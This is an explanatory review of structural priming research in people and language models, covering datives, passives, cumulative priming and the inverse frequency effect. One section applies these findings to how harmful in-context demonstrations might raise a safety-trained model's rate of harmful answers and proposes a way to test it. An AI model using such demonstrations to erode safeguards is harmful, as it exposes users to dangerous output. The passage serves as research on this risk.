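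The analogy is looser for behaviour, but if a model picks up recklessness from demonstrations as a general pattern, a few pages of harmless conversation should weaken it only partly. A developer who wanted to cancel the influence of bad examples would then need to do more than add harmless text between them and the next request.

The other prediction is that words shared by a demonstration and the request should add an effect that fades with distance. Suppose a demonstration contains "The headmaster gave the pupils a warning", and the model has to finish a sentence beginning "The pharmacist gave" or "The pharmacist showed". If the model would choose the DO structure half of the time after a demonstration of the opposite structure, then by the average human odds ratios it should choose DO about 77% of the time when the verb is the same and the demonstration is adjacent, and about 63% when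 the verb is different. With ten neutral exchanges in between, both figures should be at or below 63%. The human results also suggest that verbs should matter more than most other words, and that the extra effect should last longer if several demonstrations contain the shared word.

There is good reason to doubt that the extra effect will fade in language models. Human speakers lose the exact wording of a sentence within seconds, but a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, keeps access to it. For each new token, it calculates how relevant every earlier token in the prompt is and draws information from them accordingly, though some models restrict part of this process to nearby text. A "gave" from three thousand words ago is still available in its exact form, even with arithmetic problems in between.

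When the general pattern persists in people, it is evidence that the prime changed something lasting in the language system. A transformer could show the same persistence simply because the demonstration is still in its context, so persistence would be a poor reason to think that a model learns as people do. It would be more surprising, and so more informative, if the shared-word effect faded while the general pattern remained.

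Even then, forgetting may not be the cause. Nearby text usually predicts the next word better than distant text, so a model may learn during training to give it more weight. Interference from other uses of the word may also be the cause. An experimenter can test for this by keeping the distance constant and changing the intervening text. One version would never use "gave", and the other would use it repeatedly in sentences that are neither DO nor PO, such as "The old bridge gave way". If the shared-word effect shrinks only in the second version, competing uses of the word are responsible, but if it shrinks equally in both, distance itself matters.

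## How priming accumulates and why rare structures prime more

If one sentence can still influence a speaker ten sentences later, the influence of many sentences should add up. Psychologists use the term "cumulative priming" when a preference for a structure grows with repeated exposure. Cumulative priming matters for prompts because users often supply several demonstrations. It has also led to a theory that the size of a prime's effect depends on how unexpected the prime is.

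### Many primes instead of one

Michael Kaschak and his colleagues at Florida State University studied cumulative priming by putting all the primes in one block and the test in another. *Shared vs separate structural representations* gives examples of their sentence fragments. In the first block, students completed fragments that almost forced one structure, such as "Meghan gave the doll ..." (PO) or "Meghan gave her mother ..." (DO). In the second block, fragments such as "The soldier gave ..." allowed either, and students were more likely to use the structure they had written in the first block.

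Kaschak and Borreggine (2008), in *Is long-term structural priming affected by patterns of experience with individual verbs?*, compared first blocks that contained both structures equally often with first blocks that contained one more often. The overall balance affected what students wrote later, but the balance for a particular verb did not. Students who had used "send" only in the DO structure showed about as much priming with "send" as students who had used it equally in both. They seemed to have learned something about the structures in general and almost nothing about which verb goes with which structure.

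The same laboratory then found a flaw in this test. Each fragment in the second block came directly after another prime, which could have hidden anything the students had learned about a verb. In a follow-up, 40 students wrote 20 primes with two verbs. One verb appeared only in the DO structure and the other only in the PO structure, so the two structures were equally common overall. This time the second block contained no primes. Students used the DO structure in 50% of their sentences with the DO-only verb and 35% with the PO-only verb, an odds ratio of about 1.9.

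When the experimenters put the extra primes back, using the same verb in the opposite structure, the one recent prime outweighed the ten older ones and the difference reversed. Students used the DO structure in 22% of sentences with the DO verb and 37% of those with the PO verb. The reversal was only marginally significant in one of the two analyses, but the contrast with the version without extra primes was clear.

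These results help explain why the lexical boost seems so brief. Ten exposures to a verb in one structure created a preference that outlasted several unrelated sentences, but a single recent prime with the same verb could mask it. Speakers therefore appear to show both a strong effect that fades quickly and a weaker one that builds up.

Kaschak, Kutta and Schatschneider reported in 2011 that the weaker effect was still present when students returned a week after the first block. Hsu (2019) writes in *Children’s Adaption to Input Change Using an Abstract Syntactic Representation* that effects last this long only if people do the same task in both sessions. Perhaps people learn which structures to expect in a particular situation, as well as which are common in general.

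Hsu tested Mandarin-speaking children aged three, four and six. Mandarin speakers can put the object after the verb, as in English, or before it with the marker "ba". A block of primes with one structure influenced the children more than a single prime did, and the effect was about as large a day later as it was immediately afterwards. Other studies have found less durable effects. In *Comprehension priming in Chinese EFL learners’ reflexive pronoun interpretation*, priming affected how learners of English understood words like "himself". The effect built up over 15 primes but was gone a week later.

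### Learning from wrong predictions

Accumulation suggests learning, and the most influential proposal for how that learning works is the computer model that Chang, Gary Dell and Bock described in *Becoming syntactic* (2006). This small neural network learns an artificial version of English by predicting each sentence one word at a time. The part that learns word order is partly separate from the part that handles meaning, which allows the network to learn patterns that apply to many words.

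Suppose the prime is "The dealer sold an undercover agent some cocaine". The network processes the sentence one word at a time. After "sold", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and in this example it gives most of the probability to the thing sold, as in the PO structure. But the sentence continues with the buyer. The difference between the network's prediction and the actual word is the prediction error. The learning algorithm uses this error to adjust the network's weights slightly, so that the network would give a recipient a little more probability after a verb of this kind next time.

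The network uses the same weights to produce sentences, so when it later has to express that a man is reading a story to a boy, the adjustment makes it slightly more likely to put the boy first. The network needs no separate mechanism for priming. Chang explains that he and his colleagues simply left learning on while the model processed the prime.

The theory predicts that unexpected structures prime more than expected ones, because they cause larger errors and therefore more learning. Leftover activation, in its simplest form, does not predict this difference. Many experiments had already suggested it, including Bock's, in which only the rarer passive primed. Researchers call this the inverse frequency effect, or inverse preference effect.

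### A toy version of the rule

A single equation, far simpler than the 2006 model, is enough to show how the theory works. Let p be the probability that a speaker chooses the DO structure, and let the outcome be 1 when the speaker meets a DO sentence and 0 when the speaker meets a PO sentence. After each prime,

new p = p + 0.1 × (outcome − p).

The expression in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, 0.1, is the fraction of the error the speaker corrects at once. This value and the starting rate below are invented for illustration.

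If the speaker initially uses DO 30% of the time, a DO prime produces an error of 0.7 and raises the rate by 7 points, to 37%. A PO prime produces an error of −0.3 and lowers the rate by 3 points, to 27%. The rarer structure shifts the speaker more than twice as far, which is the inverse frequency effect.

Three successive DO primes raise the DO rate from 30% to 37%, then 43%, then 49%. The increases shrink from 7 points to 6.3 and then 5.7 because each prime is less surprising than the one before. After ten DO primes the rate is about 76%. PO is now the unexpected structure, so a single PO prime would lower the DO rate by 7.6 points, compared with 3 points at the initial 30% rate.

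An experiment that compares only the two opposite primes can't detect the asymmetry. The gap between them is 10 points (37% − 27%), and it would be the same if the speaker had started at 5% or 80%, because one prime's effect shrinks by as much as the other's grows.

However, the rule doesn't reproduce the experiment with two verbs. After ten DO primes and one PO prime, the rate would still be 68%, but one opposite prime reversed the preference in Kaschak's students. A complete account also needs a fast, short-lived process, like the one behind the lexical boost.

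### Do surprising primes have larger effects?

A rare structure may differ from a common one in other ways, such as being harder to process or more noticeable. A better test keeps the structure the same and changes only how expected it is, which is possible because verbs differ in which structure they usually take. English speakers mostly use "give" in the DO structure, so "gave the book to the man" is more surprising than a PO sentence with a verb that usually takes PO.

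*Aligning Developmental and Processing Accounts of Implicit and Statistical Learning* reviews several such tests. In recorded speech, Jaeger and Snider found that PO sentences primed more strongly when their verb occurred more often with DO. In 2010, Sarah Bernolet and Robert Hartsuiker found similar effects in a Dutch experiment, and another group found them in children aged three to six.

In the fullest version of their argument, published in 2013, Jaeger and Snider measured the surprisal of each prime, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. A structure with a probability of 70% has a surprisal of about 0.5 bits, one at 30% has 1.7 bits, and one at 1% has 6.6 bits. Primes with higher surprisal had larger effects in conversations, picture descriptions and written sentence completions. A prime's surprisal depended both on the sentences people had encountered earlier in the experiment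 and on their lifetime experience of English.

Changing people's recent experience can make a common structure start to prime. Segaert, Menenti and colleagues (2011), in *A Paradox of Syntactic Priming*, found that passive primes initially changed which structure speakers chose, while active primes only made them start speaking sooner. After the researchers altered the speakers' preference for actives, both structures influenced their choices. The toy rule implies this, since a structure gains influence when people expect it less. The speaking times also show that a prime can have an effect without changing which structure people choose.

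Languages differ in which structures are rare, so comparing them provides a further check on whether rarity strengthens priming. Wei, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Structural Priming and Inverse Preference Effects in L2 Grammaticality Judgment and Production*, report that DO sentences, which are less common than PO sentences in Dutch, prime Dutch speakers more strongly. They also cite a study in which learners of English adapted more to DO sentences and native speakers adapted more to PO sentences, in each case the rarer structure for that group. The DO structure itself therefore can't be what makes a prime strong.

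Wei and colleagues looked for the same effect in 114 Chinese students with a fairly low level of English. Half practised describing things after reading clauses such as "the reporter that the senator saw" or the more common "the reporter that was seen by the senator". The other half read unrelated sentences. In later tests of grammar and writing, the students had improved more on the rarer kind of clause. They may have had more left to learn about the clause they knew less well, so this doesn't show that error caused the learning.

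### Weak results and a rival explanation

The evidence is less consistent in stricter tests. *Do children learn from their prediction mistakes?* was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected data. Children and adults repeated a dative structure more often when it had been surprising, but the difference was not significant in the planned analyses. In an additional, unplanned analysis, it was significant only for adults. The effect could easily be real and the study too small to detect it, as experiments on moderators of priming often are. But the earlier estimates could also have been too high.

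Accumulation sometimes contradicts the toy rule too. If people meet two structures equally often, the rule pulls their choices towards 50%, so the rarer structure should become more common during the session. Wei and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment on word order in which the initially preferred order did become less common. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in their Dutch experiments, where people used the rarer form, the equivalent of "the pirate's hat", less as the session went on. They speculate that the form was most surprising at the start, and that speakers later returned to their usual habit to save effort. The toy rule would need an added return to habit to account for this.

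The theory also suggests that people with a weaker command of a structure should show more priming, since they make larger errors. Cong and Lee (2025) report in *Tracking priming-induced language recovery in aphasia with pre-trained language models* that some studies found more priming in people with aphasia than in healthy speakers, but others found equal or smaller effects.

Reading experiments are another source of doubt. Error-based learning should make an unexpected structure easier to read after a few encounters. A common test uses sentences like "The soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the raid", in which most readers first take "warned" as the main verb. In 2013 Alex Fine and his colleagues reported that readers quickly adapted to such sentences, and that sentences in which "warned" was the main verb then became harder to read. Caoimhe Harrington Stack and two colleagues did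 not find this adaptation in two experiments published in 2018, although the second closely followed the 2013 study and used a much larger sample.

Grusha Prasad and Tal Linzen (2021) tested 642 people and found that they adapted to the structure, but the effect was very small compared with how much they sped up overall as they got used to the task. They estimated that even 1,200 participants might be too few to study what makes the effect larger or smaller. Longer training appears to help. Tooley and Traxler (2018), in *Implicit Learning of Structure Occurs in Parallel with Lexically-mediated Syntactic Priming Effects*, tracked readers' eyes over five sessions and found that people spent less and less time on the difficult parts of such sentences. Chang acknowledges that abstract priming is less reliable in reading than in speech and often depends on a repeated verb.

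These results are awkward for the theory, which implies that prediction errors arise while people read or hear a sentence. It would be odd for those errors to change what people say but barely affect how they read. A possible defence is that reading time is a poor measure because it reflects many things besides grammar.

Even where the inverse frequency effect is real, prediction error may not be its cause. In 2011 David Reitter, Frank Keller and Johanna Moore published a model of priming that relies on activation in memory rather than prediction error, and it also produced accumulation, lasting priming and the inverse frequency effect. In their model, a structure's long-term activation is the logarithm of a sum over its past uses, in which older uses count for less. Because of the logarithm, an additional use raises activation less when there have already been many. Ignoring the age of each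 use, the eleventh use of a structure raises its activation by ln(11/10), or about 0.095, while the hundred-and-first raises it by ln(101/100), or about 0.010, so the rarer structure gains nearly ten times as much.

The effects of verb preference are harder for this kind of model to explain. A PO sentence adds one use to the PO structure whether its verb prefers PO or DO, so a simple count of structures predicts the same priming effect from both kinds of verb. If the model counted each verb-structure combination separately, a rarer combination would gain more from each use, but this would mainly affect later sentences with the same verb. The prime surprisal results therefore favour prediction error, though mixed replications weaken this evidence.

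### Predictions about the number and rarity of demonstrations

If demonstrations act on language models as primes act on people, their effect should grow with their number, but each additional demonstration should add less than the last. An experimenter could give a model zero, one, two, four or eight DO demonstrations, fill the remaining places with neutral exchanges, then test it with a request that allows either structure. With the invented values from the toy rule, the share of DO answers would be 30%, 37%, 43%, 54% and 70%. Whatever the exact figures, eight demonstrations should have much less than twice the effect of four.

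For behaviour that starts out very rare, this prediction depends on the scale on which the rule makes its updates. The toy rule changes probabilities directly, but the output layer of a neural network works with something closer to the logarithm of the odds. If the same kind of error correction acts on that scale instead, with a learning rate that still makes a DO prime raise 30% to 37%, the two versions agree at 30% but differ greatly at 1%.

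| Starting rate | Example | Rule applied to probabilities | Rule applied to log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% DO | One DO prime | 37% | 37% |
| 30% DO | One PO prime | 27% | 27% |
| 1% harmful answers | One harmful demonstration | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| 1% harmful answers | One safe demonstration | 0.9% | just under 1% |

In the log-odds version, successive harmful demonstrations raise the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 1.6%, 2.4% and 3.7%, and to about 36% after ten. The increases in percentage points grow at first, even though each demonstration multiplies the odds by less than the one before. A graph of harmful answers can therefore curve upwards even when there are diminishing returns. To test for them, researchers should check whether the odds ratio per demonstration shrinks.

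The second prediction is that an example should change the model's behaviour more when the model assigns it a lower probability. This is easy to test for grammar, because an experimenter can calculate the surprisal of any prime from the model's token probabilities. The experimenter could use PO demonstrations throughout, with verbs that the model usually puts in the DO structure in one condition and verbs that it usually puts in the PO structure in the other. The demonstrations with the usually-DO verbs should produce more PO answers to requests that involve neither set of verbs.

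The same reasoning suggests that one harmful example could shift a safety-trained model more than one safe example does. The model already assigns safe answers a high probability, so another one should change its behaviour very little. Both versions of the toy rule imply this asymmetry, but under one version a harmful example would make harmful answers ten times as common, and under the other only about one and a half times. The direction of the effect is therefore a more reliable prediction than its size. A single safe example should also have more influence after a long run of harmful ones than at the start of a prompt, because by then a safe answer is unexpected.

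The inference from grammar to harm is untested and could fail. Speakers have no reason to resist a surprising sentence structure, but a shocking answer in the prompt may lead a safety-trained model to detect attempted manipulation and refuse more often. The most surprising examples would then have the smallest effect, or even the opposite one. Also, a prompt doesn't change a language model's weights, so any learning like that in Chang's model would have to occur in the language model's temporary activations.

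A test would need to compare harmful demonstrations, safe demonstrations and no demonstrations, and the rate of harmful answers without demonstrations must be high enough to fall measurably. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests without demonstrations, safe demonstrations can lower that rate by at most one percentage point, so a much larger rise after harmful demonstrations might only reflect how little the rate could fall. Requests that the model answers harmfully about 20% or 30% of the time would make the comparison fairer, and they should still show the asymmetry if surprise drives it.

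## Structural priming measured in language models

The predictions in the previous sections come from experiments on people, but researchers have since run similar experiments on language models, mostly with the same dative and passive sentences. These experiments test the analogy between people and models where it should be strongest. If models don't repeat sentence structures as people do, there is little reason to expect priming research to predict anything about harmful answers.

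### From retraining to prompting

Early experiments treated priming as a kind of training. In 2019, Grusha Prasad and colleagues trained a model further on sentences with one structure, then measured how much better it predicted new sentences with that structure than sentences with the alternative. This method resembles the theory of Chang, Dell and Bock, but it is a poor guide to demonstrations, which leave the model's weights unchanged.

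Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, left the weights alone and simply put the prime before the target. They also changed the measure. Prasad's team had compared the effect of one prime on two different targets, and the result depended partly on how predictable each target was to begin with. The team corrected for this statistically, but Sinclair and colleagues found that the assumptions behind the correction did not hold in their own data. They avoided the problem by comparing the effect of two primes on a single target:

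priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime).

The two primes have the same content and differ only in structure. The experimenter gives the model a prime and the target, then adds up the log probabilities it assigns to the target's words, without having it generate any text.

Suppose a model assigns the DO target "The guest threw the lady the pot" a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ after a DO prime and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ after a PO prime. (The probabilities are this small because so many other sentences are possible.) The priming effect for DO is the natural logarithm of 3/2, or about 0.41. If the PO version, "The guest threw the pot to the lady", has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ after a PO prime and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after a DO prime, the effect for PO is the natural logarithm of 5/4, or about 0.22.

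Sinclair and colleagues point out that with such small probabilities, each score is almost the same as the logarithm of an odds ratio, and they conclude that the scores are directly comparable with the human results. The approximation is right, but the scores are not directly comparable because they use different odds. Human experiments use the odds of one structure against the other, whereas each score here uses the odds of one exact sentence against everything else the model might have written. Adding the two scores gives the figure that corresponds to the human one. After the DO prime, the odds of the DO version against the PO version are 3/4, and after the PO prime they are 2/5. The ratio of these odds is 1.875, and its logarithm is 0.63, the sum of 0.41 and 0.22.

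The two scores can also have opposite signs. If the PO sentence in the example had a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after a PO prime and 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ after a DO prime, its priming effect would be −0.22. Both versions would then be more likely after the DO prime than after the PO prime. Sinclair and colleagues call this a bias and don't count it as evidence of structural priming. But the sum of the two scores would still be positive (0.18, an odds ratio of 1.2), so a model that had to choose between the two versions would still be more likely to choose a structure after a prime that shared it. An experiment in which speakers choose between two structures couldn't detect the bias, because any increase in one structure's share of the choices reduces the other's.

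### The PRIME-LM corpus

To apply the measure, Sinclair and colleagues built PRIME-LM, a collection of about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets. They filled sentence templates with 119 nouns, 48 verbs that can be active or passive, and 16 verbs that can take either dative structure. For each structure they made 1,500 targets and paired each with ten primes.

In the core part of the corpus, prime and target share as few words as possible, a control stricter than in most human experiments. They have no nouns or verbs in common, and their nouns and verbs aren't ones that people associate with each other. If one sentence uses "a", the other uses "the", and if a PO prime uses "for", its target uses "to". Passive pairs do share "by", because English passives need it to name the actor. A typical PO prime is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", with "The professor sent the tea to the band"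 as its target.

Sinclair and colleagues tested eleven models, mainly versions and relatives of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Many showed positive effects, but only the two largest versions of GPT-2 showed them for all four structures (active, passive, PO and DO). Most of the later tests used the smaller of these two, GPT2-large. This model gave the target a higher probability after the matching prime for 81% of passives, 72% of DO sentences, 65% of PO sentences and 61% of actives (chance is 50%). Larger models did not show larger effects, though within the GPT-2 family the bias towards DO decreased with size.

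Two older models showed no notable priming. Their developers had trained them on shuffled sentences, so neighbouring sentences in the training text were unrelated. Sinclair and colleagues had expected this result, because people repeat structures when they write, and a model trained on connected text can learn from that repetition that one passive makes another more likely. The comparison is weak, however, because the two models also had an older type of architecture.

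Four further results concern factors that also affect priming in people.

Repeating words from the prime in the target greatly increased the priming effect. Sharing the verb increased it more than sharing one noun or even all the nouns, which agrees with the lexical boost found in humans. But for actives and DO sentences, the largest increase came from sharing only the function words, such as "the", "to" and "was". Sinclair and colleagues also used the target as its own prime. For DO sentences, this gave a score of 10.1, meaning the sentence was about 24,000 times as probable after an exact copy as after its PO version. All the conditions with shared words scored lower than the exact copies.

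Priming weakened for all structures when the prime was moved away from the target. Every prompt in this test had four sentences, one prime and three short fillers such as "you might come", and only the position of the prime changed. Priming fell drastically for datives but remained fairly high for actives and passives. Bock and Griffin's speakers showed the opposite pattern, with dative priming almost unchanged after ten fillers. The prediction that at least half of the effect should survive ten neutral exchanges therefore looks doubtful for datives, at least in GPT2-large.

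The effect grew with the number of primes, from one up to five. This agrees with cumulative priming in people, but the formula is flawed because it compares the target's probability after several matching primes with its probability after a single non-matching one. Five short, stilted sentences probably make another short, stilted sentence more likely regardless of its structure. A fairer baseline would be five primes with the opposite structure.

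Nonsensical primes such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate" reduced the effect in GPT2-large. The scores for passives and DO sentences shrank, and those for actives and PO sentences became negative. Ivanova's participants, by contrast, carried over the structure of nonsense as strongly as that of normal sentences. Differences in how the two experiments measured priming don't fully explain this, because both of the model's dative scores fell, and so their sum did too. GPT2-large seems to have separated structure from meaning less completely than people do. This also weakens the prediction that a demonstration will keep its effect on sentence form when something is obviously wrong with it, although a nonsensical sentence is different from a sensible one with a warning label.

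### Measuring word by word

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, returned to datives and tested eight models. These were GPT2-large, base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral (about seven billion parameters each), and Zephyr, another tuned version of Mistral.

In the core part of the corpus, targets with a high priming effect in their DO version tended to have a low one in their PO version, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77 depending on the model. Only 26 to 38% of items had a positive effect in both versions. The imbalance mostly favoured DO, and it was larger in the newer models than in GPT2-large.

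At first sight, these models show hardly any structural priming, only a general tendency for DO primes to make the next sentence more likely. To find the source of the imbalance, Jumelet and colleagues calculated the priming effect for each word of the target, and these word scores add up to the sentence score.

The PO target "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and the DO target "The girl gave the boy the ball" share their first four words. If "The girl gave the" is 20% more probable after a certain DO prime than after its PO counterpart, this adds 0.18 (the natural logarithm of 1.2) to the DO target's score and subtracts 0.18 from the PO target's score, before the targets differ. The correlation between the two scores for this part of the sentence must therefore be exactly −1. Jumelet and colleagues estimate that roughly half of each sentence score comes from these shared words.

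Counting only the words from the point where the two versions differ weakened the correlation for the chat version of Llama 2 from −0.76 to −0.52. So some of the negative correlation is real, but much of it comes from including the shared opening in the scores. The shared opening cancels out when the two scores are added, which is another reason to prefer the sum when comparing models with people. Counting items that are positive in both directions probably makes priming in models look rarer than it would in a forced choice.

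The word-by-word scores also show where in the target sentence priming appears. In principle, the noun after "The girl gave the" is enough to identify the structure, since "ball" points to PO and "boy" to DO, and human experiments have found priming at this point. In the models, priming was still uneven between the two structures at this noun and became balanced one word later, at the "to" of the PO sentence or the second "the" of the DO sentence. When prime and target shared a verb, however, the effect was already present at the noun. After a DO sentence with "gave", the model assigned a higher probability to a person, such as "boy", following the next "gave the". This resembles the link between a verb and its structures that Pickering and Branigan proposed for people.

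Repeating a noun had a much more limited effect, making that noun more probable but not the other words. An experimenter who looked only at the total probability of the sentence would see stronger "structural" priming, although the increase came from the repeated word alone.

### The weight of small words

In the verb condition, a PO prime and target normally share a preposition as well as a verb, so Jumelet and colleagues tested prepositions and determiners separately. Sharing a preposition alone made priming much stronger. Across all models, shared function words were among the best predictors of how strong the priming was.

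They describe this as a clear difference from people, citing Bock's finding that datives prime just as well without a shared preposition. That is the best available evidence on datives, but small words do play a part in human priming. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, only locatives containing "by" and a form of "be" primed passives. Models and people may differ more in how much small words matter, and in which constructions, than in whether they matter at all.

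A dative demonstration with "to" should therefore push a model towards an answer with "to" more strongly than an equally good demonstration with "for". An experimenter who wants to show that a model has picked up a structure rather than a word has to vary such words.

Jumelet and colleagues then used a regression to see which properties of the sentences predicted the size of the effect after the point where the two versions differ. Besides shared words, two of the predictors are familiar from human research. Primes to which the model assigned lower probability had larger effects, for both structures, and a DO sentence primed more strongly if its verb usually went with PO. Both are forms of the inverse frequency effect, and the next section discusses what might cause it in a model. Similarity in meaning between individual words had a weaker effect. All the factors together explained only about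 a quarter of the variation in priming between sentence pairs.

The verb preferences may also explain why DO primed more strongly than PO in the models. In people, PO tends to have the larger priming effect, and it is also the rarer structure in American English, where some studies put the ratio of PO to DO at about one to two. The models preferred PO for most of the verbs tested. If the less expected structure has more influence in both people and models, PO should prime more strongly in American speakers and DO in the models, which is what researchers have found. Jumelet and colleagues offer this only as speculation, and note a possible problem with their measure of preference. A model may give PO sentences a high probability partly because they look like ordinary sentences with an object and a prepositional phrase ("took the book to the library"). The models' ranking of verbs also bore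 little resemblance to the human ranking.

### Letting the models write

Scoring ready-made sentences shows how a prime changes a model's probabilities, but users care about what the model writes. A prime may double the probability of a structure, yet the model may still almost never use it.

Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven base models the beginning of a sentence to complete, such as "The student sent the". They chose base models to avoid the effects of instruction training. The models came from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families and had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the researchers sampled one continuation from the model's probability distribution and kept the first complete sentence.

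There were four kinds of prompt. The first contained only the beginning of a sentence. The second had a sentence without a dative before it, such as "Roger is lucky." The third had an unrelated dative sentence before it, either PO or DO, about other people and with a different verb. In the fourth, which Pucci and colleagues call coherent, the new sentence began with the recipient from the prime. For instance, after a prime in which somebody "gave a toy to a man", the new sentence began "The man sent the".

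Because there were so many sentences, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the structures. It was nearly perfect on their own template sentences, and they then checked it against 2,700 hand-labelled completions from three of the models. It agreed with the human labels in 86 to 90% of cases, but this overstates its accuracy on datives, because most completions contained no dative and were easy to classify. The classifier missed 35 to 42% of the DO sentences, and for EuroLLM, half of the sentences it labelled as PO were something else. Sentences like "The husband took the juice to the cinema in two parts", which has the shape of a PO sentence but no recipient, were typically difficult to classify.

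The following figures are averages over the seven models, calculated from the rates that Pucci and colleagues give for each one.

| What came before the unfinished sentence | PO completions | DO completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence without a dative | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| An unrelated dative with the opposite structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| An unrelated dative with the matching structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |
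| A coherent dative with the matching structure | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Every model produced each structure significantly more often after a matching prime than after any of the three alternatives. So priming occurs when models generate text as well as when they score fixed sentences.

A DO prime more than doubled the share of PO completions, from about 9% to 20% (third row), although it had the wrong structure. A sentence about somebody giving something to somebody evidently makes another such sentence more likely, even when their structures differ. A PO prime raised the share to 27%, so about 11 of the 18 added points come from meaning and only the other seven depend on the prime's structure. Anyone who compared PO primes only with an empty prompt would have attributed the whole rise to structure, and the same mistake is possible with harmful demonstrations.

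### Which structure primes more?

Pucci and colleagues found that whether PO or DO shows stronger priming depends on the measure. A matching prime raised the share of PO by 7.4 percentage points compared with the opposite prime, and the share of DO by 4.7, although this difference was only borderline significant. In relative terms, DO gained much more, since its share roughly doubled while PO's rose by a bit more than a third. They interpret the relative gain as a sign of the inverse frequency effect, because DO is the rarer structure in these models.

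The larger rise for PO in percentage points is only weak evidence against this interpretation, because the two structures started at such different rates. The baseline is a more serious problem, since the test requires a neutral prime. Both structures became a little over three times as common as they were after a neutral sentence, and the two relative increases did not differ significantly.

Many human experiments ignore completions without a dative and compare only the two structures. By that measure, the averages above give 3.3 PO completions for every DO completion after a neutral sentence, 6.4 after a PO prime and 2.2 after a DO prime. The PO prime shifted the ratio by a factor of 1.9 and the DO prime by a factor of 1.5, which is the opposite of what the inverse frequency effect predicts. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the neutral ratio depends on few DO sentences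 and on PO labels that are often wrong. But the generated text doesn't yet support the effect well either, and the evidence from fixed sentences is stronger.

By the same calculation, the odds ratio between the two opposite primes is 6.4/2.2, or about 2.9, well above the human average of 1.67 for primes without a shared word. So these base models may be more susceptible than people to an unrelated prime, but the tasks differ, and labeling errors could have raised or lowered the models' ratio.

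The hand-labelled sentences provide weaker evidence of priming. Of the 12 comparisons Pucci and colleagues made between unrelated primes and prompts with no dative, only one was significant after correction: Phi-2's PO completions rose from 6% without a prime to 22% after a PO prime. DO rates in the three models were 7%, 4% and 9% after a DO prime, against 5%, 2% and 8% without one. Each rate comes from only about a hundred sentences, far too few to detect differences of this size, so the hand-labelled data don't contradict the larger set. But the evidence that unrelated sentences prime DO in generated text therefore depends on a classifier that misses more than a third of DO sentences.

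### Coherence or repeated words?

Coherent primes had larger effects than unrelated ones, especially for DO. DO completions after a DO prime rose from 9% with unrelated primes to 21% with coherent ones, and the increase was significant in all seven models. DO completions also increased in the hand-labelled sentences, from 7% to 21%, from 4% to 18% and from 9% to 19%, but only the first two increases were significant after correction. For PO the gain was smaller (from 27% to 33%), and the hand-labelled data show no clear gain.

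Pucci and colleagues interpret this as an effect of coherence, meaning that the second sentence continues the story of the first. But they produced coherence by repeating a noun. "The man sent the" continues the story about the man who received a toy, and it also contains the word "man" for a second time. The two changes always occur together, so the experiment can't separate them. Pucci and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be partly a lexical boost. (The word-by-word results from Jumelet and colleagues suggest that a repeated noun mostly affects the noun itself, but in their sentences the noun kept its role, whereas here the recipient becomes the giver.)

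A third possibility is that a story in which someone has just received something invites a sentence in which they give something back. For example, after the prime "An attorney made a camera for an opponent", EuroLLM continued "An opponent gave the" with "attorney 10 yellow cameras". The model kept the camera as the gift but produced a DO sentence after a PO prime. If coherent prompts make both kinds of dative more common, some of the rise in matching completions has nothing to do with structure. The comparison between coherent and unrelated primes can't exclude this because it counted only completions with the matching structure.

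Small changes to the materials would help show whether coherence makes a model more likely to reuse the prime's structure or just to stay on the topic of giving. "He sent the" continues the story without repeating a noun, while "Another man, in a different city, sent the" repeats the noun but starts a new story. The test would need to count both structures after both kinds of prime.

The same difficulty affects another finding, that completions that match the prime's structure also repeat more of its words. Pucci and colleagues measured this with several scores. The simplest is the number of distinct words the prime and completion share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In the hand-labelled sentences from Phi-2 with coherent primes, this score averaged 0.22 for completions with the matching structure and 0.11 for the others.

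Part of such a difference is unavoidable. The prime "The princess gave a book to the man" and the completion "letter to a girl" share "to" and "a" out of nine different words, which gives a score of 0.22. The same prime and the completion "girl a letter" share only "a", again out of nine, which gives 0.11. The word "to", which belongs to the structure, doubles the score. This doesn't explain all of the difference, because DO completions have no preposition to share and still repeated more words when they matched their prime. But repeated structure and repeated words are hard to separate by comparing completions after the fact.

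Some of the matching completions may be close copies of the prime's whole pattern. Pucci and colleagues argue against this because about 70% of the matching completions were longer than the prime. But in their data, 37% of matching DO completions had exactly the same length as the prime, compared with 5% of non-matching ones. For PO, the shares were 26% and 9%. Models seem to often reuse the structure in a longer sentence, but in a sizeable minority of cases they may put new words into the prime's template.

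### How closely models resemble people

Most of these comparisons between models and people rely on separate experiments with different sentences. In 2026 Arabella Sinclair and four colleagues published a direct comparison, *Structural priming in humans and large language models*, in the *Journal of Memory and Language*. According to Pucci and colleagues, it confirmed that models show reliably stronger priming for DO than for PO. It also found that models predict human priming less well when prime and target share function words, perhaps because repeated words affect models more than people. For individual sentences, model and human responses can go in opposite directions. Sinclair had already distinguished such micro-level differences from macro-level behaviour in an October 2024 talk, *Are Language Models good models of human linguistic behaviour?*

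The human research may therefore correctly predict the direction of the average effect over hundreds of demonstrations, but still be wrong about the effect of the five that a user puts in a prompt.

The best argument that models carry over something more abstract than words comes from priming across languages. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) found priming even when the prime and target were in different languages. A Dutch "aan" can't make an English "to" more likely by simple repetition, although a multilingual model may well have learned that the two words correspond. Bilingual people show the same kind of priming.

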